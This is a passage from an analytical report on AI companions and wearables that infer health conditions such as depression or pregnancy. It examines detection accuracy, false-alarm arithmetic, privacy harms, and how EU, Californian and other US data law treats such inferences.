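Apple has a much larger dataset. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.5 billion hours of Apple Watch and iPhone data from about 162,000 study volunteers. Each input was a week of 27 hourly measures, such as steps, walking speed, resting heart rate and breathing rate at night. The model condensed each week into an embedding and learned, without health labels, to give similar embeddings to weeks from the same person.

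The team then fitted simple linear models to predict 57 health-related outcomes from these embeddings. They kept each person's data entirely in either the training or the test set.

For pregnancy, the researchers compared data from 430 pregnancies that ended in delivery with data from more than 24,000 women under 50. The embeddings alone gave an AUROC of 0.864. Adding a second model, which read the raw signal from the watch's optical pulse sensor, raised this to 0.921. Pregnancy changes both the body and daily habits, so it makes sense that the two sources worked better together.

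The result is strong, but the researchers counted every week from nine months before the birth to one month after it as "pregnant", and the later months are presumably easier to recognize than the first. The result therefore doesn't show that a watch can detect a pregnancy before its wearer does. The AUROC was 0.926 for white women and 0.713 for Black women, for whom a much simpler model did better. The size of that gap is uncertain because the numbers in the smaller groups were low.

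A classifier with a high AUROC can also produce many false alarms. If the scores for weeks of pregnancy and other weeks followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.921 would allow a sensitivity of 80 percent with a specificity of about 88 percent. Only about 1 percent of the weeks in the test data were weeks of pregnancy, so roughly 6 in 100 alarms would be correct.

The same combined model reached 0.799 for depression, against 0.728 for a simple model based on weekly averages, age, sex and body mass index. But the survey asked whether a doctor had *ever* diagnosed depression, and 39 percent of the people in the test said yes. A companion using such a model could bring up an illness that its user recovered from ten years ago, and the model would not help it detect a new episode.

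Erturk and colleagues also tested sleep, using data from about 35,000 people. Their combined model explained 60 percent of the variation in weekly sleep duration, but only 38 percent for deep sleep and 39 percent for REM sleep. The reference values were the watch's own sleep estimates, so these figures measure how well one algorithm reproduced another's estimates on the same wrist. For sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops at night, the reference was a self-reported diagnosis. The AUROC was 0.830, but the simple model already reached 0.791.

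The volunteers were not typical of the United States either. Only 36 percent of those in the training data were women, 79 percent were white, and all owned an Apple Watch. Erturk and colleagues say they can't tell how well the model would work with other devices.

### Blood pressure alerts

Apple's hypertension alert is backed by better evidence. Hypertension, or high blood pressure, often has no symptoms, so people can learn something new from the alert. The watch's optical sensor records the pulse in the background, and an algorithm checks for possible signs of hypertension over 30 days. Apple's submission to the US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2025), describes a trial in which 2,229 people with no previous diagnosis wore a watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home with an approved monitor. The main analysis covered the 1,863 who provided at least 15 days of usable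 data.

The alert had a sensitivity of 41.2 percent and a specificity of 92.3 percent. It caught 53.7 percent of the more severe, stage 2 cases. Japan's regulator, the PMDA, reports almost identical figures and gives the counts behind them. Of the 343 people who received an alert, 243 had hypertension and 100 did not. Another 331 people had hypertension but received no alert. Apple had set targets of 30 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity in advance, and the alert met both.

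An Apple Watch hypertension alert is fairly informative, but getting no alert is much less so. HealthDay's *Apple Watch May Not Identify All Individuals With Undiagnosed Hypertension* summarizes a study in which Jordana Cohen and colleagues applied the trial's results to a national survey of US adults. They estimated that 69.1 percent of people who got an alert would have hypertension, compared with 21 percent of those who got none. Cohen's department at the University of Pennsylvania, Penn DBEI, warns that getting no alert could give people false confidence. University of Utah Health (2026), whose researchers also worked on the study, advises people to confirm an alert with a proper blood pressure measurement.

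The alert's performance also depends on who wears the watch. Its sensitivity was about 30 percent lower in people under 60 than in older people, and its specificity was slightly higher. In the trial, 31.4 percent of people had hypertension. If only 5 percent did, about 22 percent of alerts would be correct.

Some conditions produce a more direct signal. Atrial fibrillation, for example, is an irregular heartbeat, which produces an irregular pulse. A meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, found a pooled sensitivity of 94.8 percent, although it was only 66 percent for Fitbit devices. Depression has no equivalent signal. A wristband can measure only some of its possible effects, such as restless sleep, and these have many other causes.

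### How many alarms would be right

The companion's maker can use sensitivity and specificity to work out the predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are right. If Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and p is the share of users who are depressed, then:

Predictive value = Se·p / (Se·p + (1 − Sp)·(1 − p))

Suppose that 8 percent of users are depressed and that the companion detects depression with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 85 percent. Among 1,000 users, 80 are depressed, and the companion flags 64 of them. It also flags 138 of the other 920, or 15 percent. So 64 of its 202 alarms, or 32 percent, are correct.

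The next table repeats this calculation with the published figures. All counts are per 1,000 users.

| Source of the figures | Sensitivity | Specificity | Users depressed | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 85% | 8% | 64 | 138 | 32% |
| Liu and colleagues, detection | 89% | 93% | 8% | 71 | 64 | 53% |
| Liu and colleagues, detection | 89% | 93% | 20% | 178 | 56 | 76% |
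| Liu and colleagues, episodes | 86% | 65% | 8% | 69 | 322 | 18% |
| Hehlmann and colleagues, wristband only | 73.0% | 83.3% | 8% | 58 | 153 | 28% |

Even with the pooled detection figures, which are probably too optimistic, almost half the alarms would be false. That share would be much lower if 20 percent of users were depressed, as might be the case in a clinic. A maker that tests its device on patients and then sells it to everyone should therefore expect a larger share of false alarms in homes than in its tests.

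New cases of depression are even harder to detect reliably, because far fewer people become depressed in any given month than are already depressed. If 1 percent of users became depressed in a month, the pooled detection figures would give 9 true alarms and 69 false ones, so only 11 percent of the alarms would be right.

### Weekly checks and a stricter threshold

The table above assumes that the companion checks each user once, but a device in the home would probably check every week. Repeated checks make the companion more likely to detect depression in a user who has it, but also more likely to flag someone who is well. The maker can reduce false alarms by requiring two alarms in a row or by raising the score at which the companion reacts.

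The figures below use the same worked example of 1,000 users, 80 of whom are depressed. They assume that errors in different weeks are independent and that nobody's condition changes. The figures for the stricter threshold also assume, as before, that scores follow a bell curve.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 80% | 85% | 64 | 138 | 32% |
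| Any alarm in four weekly checks | 99.8% | 52.2% | 80 | 440 | 15% |
| Alarms in two weeks out of two | 64% | 97.8% | 51 | 21 | 71% |
| One check with a stricter threshold | 50% | 97% | 40 | 28 | 59% |

The companion would have wrongly flagged almost half of the users who are well after four weeks, and 86 percent of them after twelve. The stricter threshold cuts false alarms from 138 to 28, but the companion then misses half of the depressed users, so the absence of a flag is weaker evidence that a user is not depressed.

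In real life, errors about the same person are not independent. Someone who works nights, for example, will look unusual every week. The FDA summary for Apple's hypertension alert offers a rare measurement of this effect. In a longer study, 187 people without hypertension went through six 30-day periods, and 86.4 percent of them never received a false alert. If the errors had been independent, only 62 percent would have avoided one, given a specificity of 92.3 percent per period. Most of the false alerts came in the first month.

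Repeated checks may therefore do less damage than the table suggests, though the same people would repeatedly get the false alarms. Requiring two alarms in a row would also help less, because a night worker would trigger both. To measure this, the maker has to follow users for months and count how many healthy users ever receive an alarm.

### Wrong inferences mislead and right ones expose

A more accurate companion would make fewer mistakes, but accuracy alone doesn't determine whether it should draw the inference. False alarms waste people's time and worry them. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *An Apple (Watch) a Day* mentions a 2020 case study in which heart-rhythm notifications led to repeated, unnecessary visits to emergency rooms and doctors. A missed case can also do harm if the user takes the lack of a warning as a sign that they are fine and puts off seeing a doctor.

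Morgado also warns that a model may correctly detect that someone is unusual but wrongly treat this as illness. The same pattern of movement can mean different things depending on a person's job, income or culture. A retired user who rarely leaves the house may be depressed, or may like being at home. More data of the same kind would not necessarily distinguish the two, because the difference depends on how the user feels about staying home and whether it causes problems.

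Correct inferences can expose users, and this risk grows with the detector's sensitivity. A perfect detector would identify all 80 depressed users in the example, including those who did not want anyone to know. A pregnant user may not have told her partner, or may not have decided whether to continue the pregnancy, and a correct message on a shared screen could do more harm than a wrong one. Morgado also points out that technology companies, which answer mainly to their shareholders, hold more and more of this kind of data. Better accuracy makes the data more valuable to them and to anyone else who obtains it.

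The maker therefore has to judge accuracy together with what the companion does next and who finds out.

### The evidence each use would need

The least risky use is a private prompt that names no illness. The companion might tell its user that she has slept badly for two weeks and offer her the PHQ-9. If she is well, she loses a few minutes. A predictive value of about a third could be acceptable here if she can turn the prompts off. The maker would still need to run a home test like the one for emotion recognition and count how many needless prompts a user gets in a year.

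Telling a user that she may be depressed requires more testing. The trial of the blood pressure alert is a reasonable model because it recruited people without a diagnosis, set its targets in advance and compared the results with an independent measurement. For depression, that measurement could be an interview by a clinician who hasn't seen the companion's score. To estimate a sensitivity of around 80 percent to within 10 percentage points, the maker needs about 62 depressed participants. If 8 percent of people are depressed, it has to recruit nearly 800 people, and more if it wants separate results for men and women or for different age groups. The companion may also need clearance as a medical device.

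The message should lead to a better test. According to AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, Apple's alert encourages people to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days and then talk to their doctor. The companion could similarly suggest a questionnaire and then an appointment.

If the companion changes its behavior without telling the user, for instance by using a softer tone or avoiding the subject of work, she can't correct a mistake. Accuracy figures can't show whether such changes help. To find out, the maker would have to compare the self-reported wellbeing of users who get them with that of users who don't. It should also check what happens to people the companion wrongly classifies as depressed.

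A report to the user's doctor would be most useful if it showed how she has changed over time, but most of the evidence doesn't address such changes. Hehlmann and colleagues compared people with one another, and Amin and colleagues found only one long study that could distinguish the stages of depression. The maker would need to follow the same people through periods of illness and health. The companion's probabilities would also have to pass the same calibration check as its emotion labels.

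An alert to a relative needs the most evidence, since the user can't take it back. In the worked example, the companion would contact 202 families, worrying 138 of them needlessly and revealing a user's depression to the other 64. The maker should therefore run a randomized trial to find out whether such alerts get people help sooner, and whether they damage relationships or make users hide how they feel.

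The case for contacting a relative is stronger when someone is in immediate danger, but a depression score doesn't measure that. Most depressed people are not in immediate danger, and a person in a crisis may not have had two weeks of depressive symptoms beforehand. Only one of the 42 studies that Shen and colleagues reviewed dealt with suicidal thoughts. The maker would need to test an emergency alert separately, counting missed crises and false alarms, rather than rely on the figures for depression.

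## Deciding whether the inference is personal and sensitive data in Europe

Suppose the companion passes its tests and then stores the note "low mood, 14 days" about its user. If that note is personal data, it is covered by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. The maker is then the controller, the company that decides why and how to process the data and is legally responsible for it. It needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that the user's interests do not override.

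If the note is also special category data, Article 9 bars the maker from processing it unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. The special categories are health, sex life, sexual orientation, race and ethnicity, political views, religious and philosophical beliefs, membership of a trade union, genetic data, and biometrics when a company uses them to identify someone. Emotions are not on the list, so the law may treat a note about sadness differently from a note about depression.

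### Whether an inference is personal data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person." The definition makes no exception for information that a company inferred. But the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, needed several judgments to establish when an assessment of someone "relates to" that person.

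The first of these judgments, *YS* (2014), favored companies. People who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal memo in which an official had analyzed their case. Applying the law that preceded the GDPR, the Court held that the facts about the applicants in the memo were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. The Court reasoned that applicants could check whether their nationality or date of birth was right, but could not check a legal argument in the same way. On that reasoning, a company might have treated an inference such as "probably depressed" as its own analysis and withheld it from the person it described.

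*Nowak* (2017) made that argument much weaker. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. "Any information" includes opinions and assessments, and information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them.

The companion's note meets all three tests, although meeting one would be enough. Its content is the user's mood, its purpose is to assess her, and its effect may be a message to her sister. The tests also cover information that does not seem to be about a person. "Curtains closed at noon" describes a window, but it relates to the user once the companion counts it as a sign of depression.

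The Court has not overruled *YS*, so some of the maker's reasoning probably remains outside the definition of personal data. A general rule such as "less than five hours of sleep raises the score" does not relate to any particular person. But the score it gives this user is much more like an examiner's comment than a legal argument.

*EDPS v SRB* (2025) dealt with the other half of the definition, whether the person is identifiable. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without telling the commenters that it might do so. The Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them, because an opinion expresses its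 author's thinking. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which kept the key to the codes, but for Deloitte only if it had realistic means of identifying the commenters. The SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether it could identify them itself when it collected the comments, so it still had that duty even though it shared the comments in coded form.

The companion's maker could therefore send coded data to a research partner that cannot identify the users. The data might not be personal data for the partner, but they would still be personal data for the maker.

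A false inference is personal data too. In a 2007 joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities took the view that information need not be true or proven to count as personal data. The GDPR supports this view because it gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, which would be pointless if inaccurate data fell outside the definition. The companion's false alarms are therefore personal data, and the users it wrongly flags have the most reason to want to see what it stored.

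### Whether it is also special category data

Article 9 applies to data "revealing" ethnic origin, beliefs or political opinions, and to data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court first considered how far those words cover inferences. A Lithuanian law required people receiving public funds to declare their interests, and the authorities published the declarations online, including details about the person's "spouse, cohabitee or partner". Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* reports that the applicant did not file a declaration and was sanctioned.

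Most readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The law firm Wiggin explains that the Court refused to exclude such deductions because doing so would have protected some kinds of sensitive data less than others. The argument for excluding them was that "concerning" in Article 9 seems to require a closer link than "revealing". Data fall under Article 9 if someone can derive a sensitive trait from them by an "intellectual processing operation", such as comparison or deduction, a phrase quoted by another law firm, Pinsent Masons. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* applies the ruling to all the categories, including health, and notes that a controller needs a basis under both Article 6 and Article 9.

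*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) extended this to data that companies collect in bulk. Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta combining Facebook accounts with records of what users did on other websites and apps, some of which dealt with dating, politics or health. The Court held that Article 9 applies if those records can reveal a sensitive trait of the user or anyone else, whether or not the information is correct or the company set out to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole batch under the prohibition. A microphone in a kitchen also collects both kinds of data together and cannot separate them as it records.

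The Court then considered uncertain inferences in *Lindenapotheke* (2024). A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued. Nobody could be sure that the customers were buying for themselves. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, thought the orders were not health data because they allowed only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions. The Court disagreed and held that a customer's name, address and choice of medicine are health data even if the medicine is only probably for that customer.

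The insulin pen in the user's fridge is a similar case. Under *Lindenapotheke*, doubt about whose pen it is would not exclude an image of the pen from Article 9, and under *Meta*, it would not matter whether the user or her husband has diabetes.

### Whether the maker has to intend the inference

Read literally, these judgments cover a great deal. A surname can suggest ethnic origin, a grocery order can suggest a religion, and almost any video shows something about someone's health. If all of this is special category data, a shop would need an Article 9 exception to film a customer with a walking stick. Most shops could not get one, because they cannot realistically ask everyone who walks in for explicit consent.

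Regulators have therefore tended to look at the purpose of the processing. In 2020, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued guidelines on video devices. Under these guidelines, footage of a person in a wheelchair is not special category data in itself, but becomes so if someone processes it to deduce a sensitive trait. The guidelines predate all three judgments.

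Guidance from the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes a similar approach, based on how certain an inference is and whether the organization draws it deliberately. A reasonably certain inference probably counts as special category data. An educated guess does not, even if it is right, unless the organization is processing the data in order to treat the person differently because of that guess. The UK kept the wording of Article 9 when it left the EU, but its courts do not have to follow Court of Justice judgments given after 2020, including *OT*, *Meta* and *Lindenapotheke*.

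In the EU, a company can no longer argue that data fall outside Article 9 merely because it did not want to learn anything sensitive; *Meta* expressly rules that out. It is still unsettled how easy the deduction has to be, and for whom. In *OT* and *Lindenapotheke*, any reader could get from the data to the trait in one step. Inferring depression from a voice recording takes a trained model, which may be wrong more often than it is right. The Court has not said how probable a conclusion must be, or whether data count as sensitive for a company that does not have such a model but could buy one.

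A good argument for the broad reading is that harm does not depend on the collector's intentions. A thief who steals a year of kitchen recordings can run a depression detector on them whether or not the maker ever did. The argument against it is that a category that includes nearly all data no longer identifies which data needs special care. Daniel Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, argues that inference has made lists of sensitive data unworkable, and that the law should instead regulate according to use, harm and risk. That would suit the companion's case quite well, since a prompt to see a doctor and a tip to an insurer could use the same data. But regulators would have to judge each use separately, and a company would find it harder to know in advance what it may do.

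Norway, which is not in the EU but applies the GDPR, applied the broad reading in October 2026. According to EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the Norwegian authority fined Xandr, an advertising technology company now owned by Microsoft, over data from Grindr, a dating app aimed at gay, bi, trans and queer people. Xandr helped auction the app's advertising space in real time. The data included at least the fact that a person was using Grindr, along with their advertising ID and IP address. The authority classified this as data concerning sexual orientation. The fine was 92 million kroner, which noyb's *Privacy win* (2026) converts to about €8.5 million. noyb is the privacy organization that filed the complaint jointly with the Norwegian Consumer Council in 2020.

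The EDPB's summary does not suggest that Xandr had to label anyone as gay for Article 9 to apply. Data showing that someone used Grindr was enough, although some users may be there out of curiosity. Xandr had relied on the consent that Grindr collected, but the authority found that consent invalid. It held that each company involved must check for itself that consent is valid and covers its own processing. If a companion maker buys speech analysis from another firm and they jointly decide how to use the data, the maker should expect both firms to be held responsible for the analysis.

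### The companion's audio, features and stored flag

The companion handles data about its user's mood in several forms, and the maker can ask both questions about each form. The table assumes that the data are linked to the user's account.

| Form | Personal data? | Special category data? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw audio from the kitchen | Yes | Yes if the maker records it to detect depression, or if someone mentions an illness; otherwise disputed |
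| Unlabeled feature vector | Yes for the maker; for a recipient without names, only if it can identify the user | Yes if it feeds the depression detector; otherwise disputed |
| Stored "low mood" flag | Yes, even if it is wrong | Almost certainly, as data about mental health |

The raw audio relates to the user because it contains her voice and words. If she tells a friend on the phone that her doctor has changed her antidepressants, the recording is health data under any interpretation. If she only asks for a timer, whether the recording is health data depends on why the maker keeps it. This maker wants to detect depression, so even the regulators who look at purpose would apply Article 9 from the moment of recording. The maker of a simple kitchen timer with a microphone could argue that Article 9 does not apply, but *Meta*'s rule on batches would make that difficult if the timer recorded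 all day.

The feature vector is a list of numbers that summarizes, say, a week of speech and movement. It is plainly personal data for the maker, which knows whose week it was, even though no person can read the numbers. Replacing the name with a code may not make the vector anonymous to a recipient. The Apple Watch model of Erturk and colleagues gives similar vectors to weeks from the same person, so a recipient who has one week's vector with a name attached might be able to match others to it.

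Whether the vector is *sensitive* depends on whether the maker's intention matters, which is disputed. In the same study, such vectors also helped to detect pregnancy. It would be odd to treat numbers from which a company can compute a probable pregnancy as less sensitive than an order for cough syrup. On the purpose-based view, though, a vector that the maker uses only to count steps would remain ordinary personal data.

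The stored flag is the clearest case. The GDPR defines health data as data about a person's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. A note of low mood over two weeks, which the maker created to detect depression, almost certainly meets that definition, though a note that the user sounded irritated at dinner probably does not. Calling the field "wellbeing level 2" would not change the classification, because the maker knows what level 2 means. The flag's poor accuracy does not change it either, because whether a flag is correct is irrelevant under *Meta*.

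An inference that the companion never stores can also fall under the GDPR, because "processing" includes any use of personal data. When the general model detects the insulin pen and suggests a menu low in sugar, the maker is processing an image that may reveal an illness, even if it deletes the image a second later. The image is probably special category data under the EU cases. The inference might be only an educated guess under the UK guidance, but the maker arguably treats the user differently by basing the menu on it.

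The maker of a depression detector should therefore assume that Article 9 applies at every stage and will normally need the user's explicit consent. The dispute over intention matters much more to makers of general assistants, which draw sensitive inferences that nobody asked for.

### Which rights reach an inference

Once an inference is personal data, the user has rights over it, but the GDPR's authors wrote most of these with facts in mind.

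Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her personal data, which under EDPB guidance includes inferred data. She can therefore ask for the "low mood" flag as well as the recordings behind it. But a feature vector would mean nothing to her without an explanation, and she cannot get a copy of an inference that was not kept after it affected one menu.

She has a stronger claim to an explanation if the inference leads to an automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the procedure had actually used her data. The credit agency could not refuse just by citing trade secrets. It would have to submit them to an authority or a court, which would weigh the two interests.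 A companion that only softens its tone in response to an inference does not make such a decision. One that sends its score to an insurer might, because *SCHUFA* (2023) treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it.

The right to take one's data to a competitor, under Article 20, does not cover inferences. It covers only data that the person "provided", and guidelines from 2017 include the heartbeat that a wearable records but exclude the provider's assessment of the user's health. A user who switches to another device can therefore take her pulse data with her, but this right does not extend to the health assessment. She may not want to transfer the assessment, but the old maker still has it until she asks for its erasure.

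The right to correct inaccurate data, in Article 16, is the one that fits inferences worst. In *Nowak*, the Court held that accuracy depends on what the data are for. An exam script records what the candidate knew on the day, so he cannot use the right to improve his answers, though he could complain if the examiners had mixed up two scripts. By the same logic, a maker could argue that a score of 0.72 accurately records what its model calculated, even if the user feels well.

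Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argue in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (in Our Opinion)!* (2020) that the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to opinions about people. Their view seems right for the companion, because its maker keeps the score to judge whether she is depressed, and a wrong score is inaccurate for that purpose. She would still have to show that the score is wrong. A recent questionnaire or a letter from her doctor might do so, but would give the maker more health data. If the data are incomplete, she can also add a statement, for example that she sleeps badly because she has a newborn. Under Article 18, she can have the use of a disputed flag restricted while the maker checks it.

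Erasure is easier to obtain. If the processing rests on the user's consent, she can withdraw it, and the maker must delete the flag unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. The maker must also tell anyone who received the flag that it has been deleted, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But deleting the flag does not stop the companion from drawing the same conclusion again from the same recordings. The user needs the maker to stop the analysis, and perhaps to delete the source data and any other memory that the flag influenced.

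The right to object usually does not apply to these inferences. Article 21 covers processing based on a legitimate interest or a public task, and a maker that relies on consent uses neither basis. The user can withdraw consent instead, with much the same effect. The right to object would matter more for guests, who have not consented, provided they know about the inference.

### A right to reasonable inferences

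In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019) argue that a new right is needed to address these gaps. In their view, the law protects inferences less than the data people provide, even though inferences often have more effect on how companies treat people. They read *YS* and *Nowak* as leaving the soundness of an assessment to be judged under other laws.

The proposed right would apply to "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before drawing one, a controller would have to explain why the source data are an acceptable basis for it, why the conclusion is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

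Under the proposal, the companion's maker would have to justify treating closed curtains or missed calls as evidence of depression, and publish results from a home test rather than a laboratory. The proposal also covers accurate inferences, which correction cannot address. Even if a companion could reliably detect early pregnancy from pulse and sleep, its maker would have to explain why a device bought to play music should do so.

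One objection is that the GDPR already demands much of this. It requires processing to be fair and limited to a stated purpose, and the maker of such a device would have to carry out a data protection impact assessment before launch. Wachter and Mittelstadt would answer that individuals have trouble holding a company to general principles, whereas if the company had to justify each kind of inference, anyone could read the justification and check it. Companies would also resist publishing which signals they use, to protect their trade secrets. And whether an inference is "acceptable" is a moral question that the company would be the first to judge, and it would judge in its own favor.

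The proposal is also hard to apply to general models, which matters more now than it did in 2019. The maker of a built-in detector can justify its inferences in advance, but nobody can do this for a general model's incidental inferences. The model's maker could justify classes of inference, such as "health conditions visible in the kitchen", but the justification would prove less as the classes became vaguer. The right also applies only when an inference leads to an important decision, so it might not cover a companion that quietly stops mentioning work because of something it inferred.

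### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission has been trying to loosen some of these definitions through the Digital Omnibus, its November 2025 package of proposals to amend the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. A leaked early draft would have removed much of the protection that *OT* gives. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* reports that the draft limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a special category, so a political opinion that a company inferred from browsing history would have lost its protection. The companion's stored flag might still have qualified because it more or less names a condition, but the sleep data and feature vectors behind it probably would not have.

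The Commission dropped this change from the published proposal but kept another, to the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the amended Article 4(1) would have established that data are not necessarily personal just because somebody could use them to identify an individual. The Commission presented this as writing *EDPS v SRB* into law. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

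The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, had already removed the new definition in a Council draft of February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the change, arguing that what was left of the reform had mostly moved into explanatory recitals and EDPB guidance, neither of which binds like an article of the law, and that the EDPB would gain power. The Council was due to settle its position that month, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, as AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports.

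The Council reached agreement on October 21, 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. The text leaves the definition in Article 4 unchanged, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (KIberblick, 2026), but a new Article 25a brings back part of what the Commission wanted. Coded data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If that party passed the data to someone who can, the GDPR would apply again. The GDPR would always apply to a contractor working on the companion maker's behalf, so the maker could not escape it by having a cloud provider analyze coded audio on its instructions.

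The Council wants a narrow exception to Article 9 for AI systems and models that contain sensitive data only as an incidental residue. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. A depression detector could not use this exception, because its purpose is to process health data.

The exception would do little to cover the insulin pen either. A recital in an earlier Council of the EU draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated May 21, states that the exception does not cover sensitive data that reach a system through prompts while it is in use. An image that the user's camera sends with her question about dinner looks very much like part of a prompt. Under the same recital, the company should also prevent leftover sensitive data from being "used to infer outputs", and a low-sugar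 menu based on the pen would be such an output.

The most disputed part of the Council's text is Article 88bis, which would let companies rely on a legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop and operate AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' profits would generally prevail over users' rights. KIberblick reads it more mildly, since the company's interest would still have to be weighed against the user's, and the user could still object. Even on noyb's reading, Article 88bis supplies only a ground under Article 6, so the companion's maker would still need an exception under Article 9 for the "low mood" flag.

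The right of access could become a little weaker, because the Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests. KIberblick notes that the Council's press release does not specify how much easier. In the May draft, examples of abuse included making a request to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation, and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Repeated requests would not automatically count as excessive, which matters because a user whose companion draws new conclusions every week has to keep asking to keep track of them.

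None of this is law yet. The Council can begin negotiating with the European Parliament only when Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. In early October, Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still in strong disagreement, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 amendments to the proposals on the GDPR and on cookies. A maker that launches a companion in the meantime has to follow the current Articles 4 and 9, both of which the Court reads broadly.

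## Deciding what United States and Chinese data law requires

In 2026 the United States still had no general federal privacy statute. Congress has instead passed separate laws for health care, banking and online services for children, and the states have partly filled the gap. A user's rights over the companion's "low mood" flag therefore differ between Baltimore and Los Angeles, while they are much the same in Paris and Vienna. Several state laws explicitly mention inferences, which the GDPR's definitions do not.

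### Why HIPAA rarely covers a companion

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects health information according to who holds it. It binds health insurers, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for them. A psychiatrist's note that the user is depressed falls under HIPAA, but the same words in the companion's memory do not, because its maker sold her a device and is not her health care provider. Washington State lawmakers cited this gap as a reason for the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (Washington State Legislature, 2023), noting that HIPAA does not cover data collected by "certain apps and websites."

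HIPAA binds the maker as a contractor if a hospital gives the companion to its patients and the maker analyzes their data on the hospital's behalf. The Washington and Maryland laws exempt the information that HIPAA protects. If the user instead forwards a report from her wristband to her doctor, HIPAA protects the doctor's copy but not the maker's.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule for companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records. The rule treats an unauthorized disclosure as a breach even if nobody hacked the company. It only requires the company to notify people after a breach and does not limit what a companion may infer.

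### California's right to see an inference

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 applies to businesses that exceed certain size thresholds, such as annual revenue of $25 million, which the state now adjusts for inflation. Its definition of personal information includes "inferences drawn from any of the information identified in this subdivision" if they serve "to create a profile about a consumer". The profile may reflect the person's characteristics, behavior or "psychological trends", among other things.

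In *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), California's Attorney General and his deputy concluded that people can see inferences a company generated itself if two conditions are met. The company must have drawn the inference from a kind of information on the statute's list, which includes audio and visual data, and must have used it to build a profile. A company that works out a nine-digit zip code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it, for example, does not meet the second condition. A stored "low mood" flag meets both. If a companion inferred diabetes from an insulin pen and offered a low-sugar menu, that inference might not meet the second condition if the companion kept no record of it.

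The state legislator who requested the opinion had suggested that companies might not have to disclose such inferences, because they generate them rather than collect them. Bonta and Lee replied that the right to know covers everything a business has collected "about" a person, and that creating an inference counts as collecting it. Under the opinion, the maker may keep its depression algorithm secret, but it has to give the user the algorithm's conclusion about her unless it can show that the conclusion itself is a trade secret. Merely calling the information "proprietary" would not be enough. The opinion does not bind courts, though they usually give such opinions weight.

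The user's right to have the flag deleted is less certain than her right to access it. Bonta and Lee describe the right to delete as covering information that a business collects *from* people. She can therefore ask the maker to delete her recordings, but the maker could argue that this right doesn't cover the flag, because its own model produced it.

In 2020, voters amended the act to add a category of sensitive personal information, which includes information that a business collects and analyzes about someone's health. A user can tell the business to limit its use of such data to providing the service and a few other purposes, such as security. This right does not apply if the business handles the data without aiming to infer characteristics about her. The exemption could cover a kitchen timer that happens to record a conversation about antidepressants, but not a depression detector. The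 maker's purpose therefore matters more in California than under the EU's case law.

California does not require the maker to ask before it infers that an adult user is depressed. The maker has to give notice and keep its data collection proportionate to its purposes, but it is up to the user to request the inference or limit its use.

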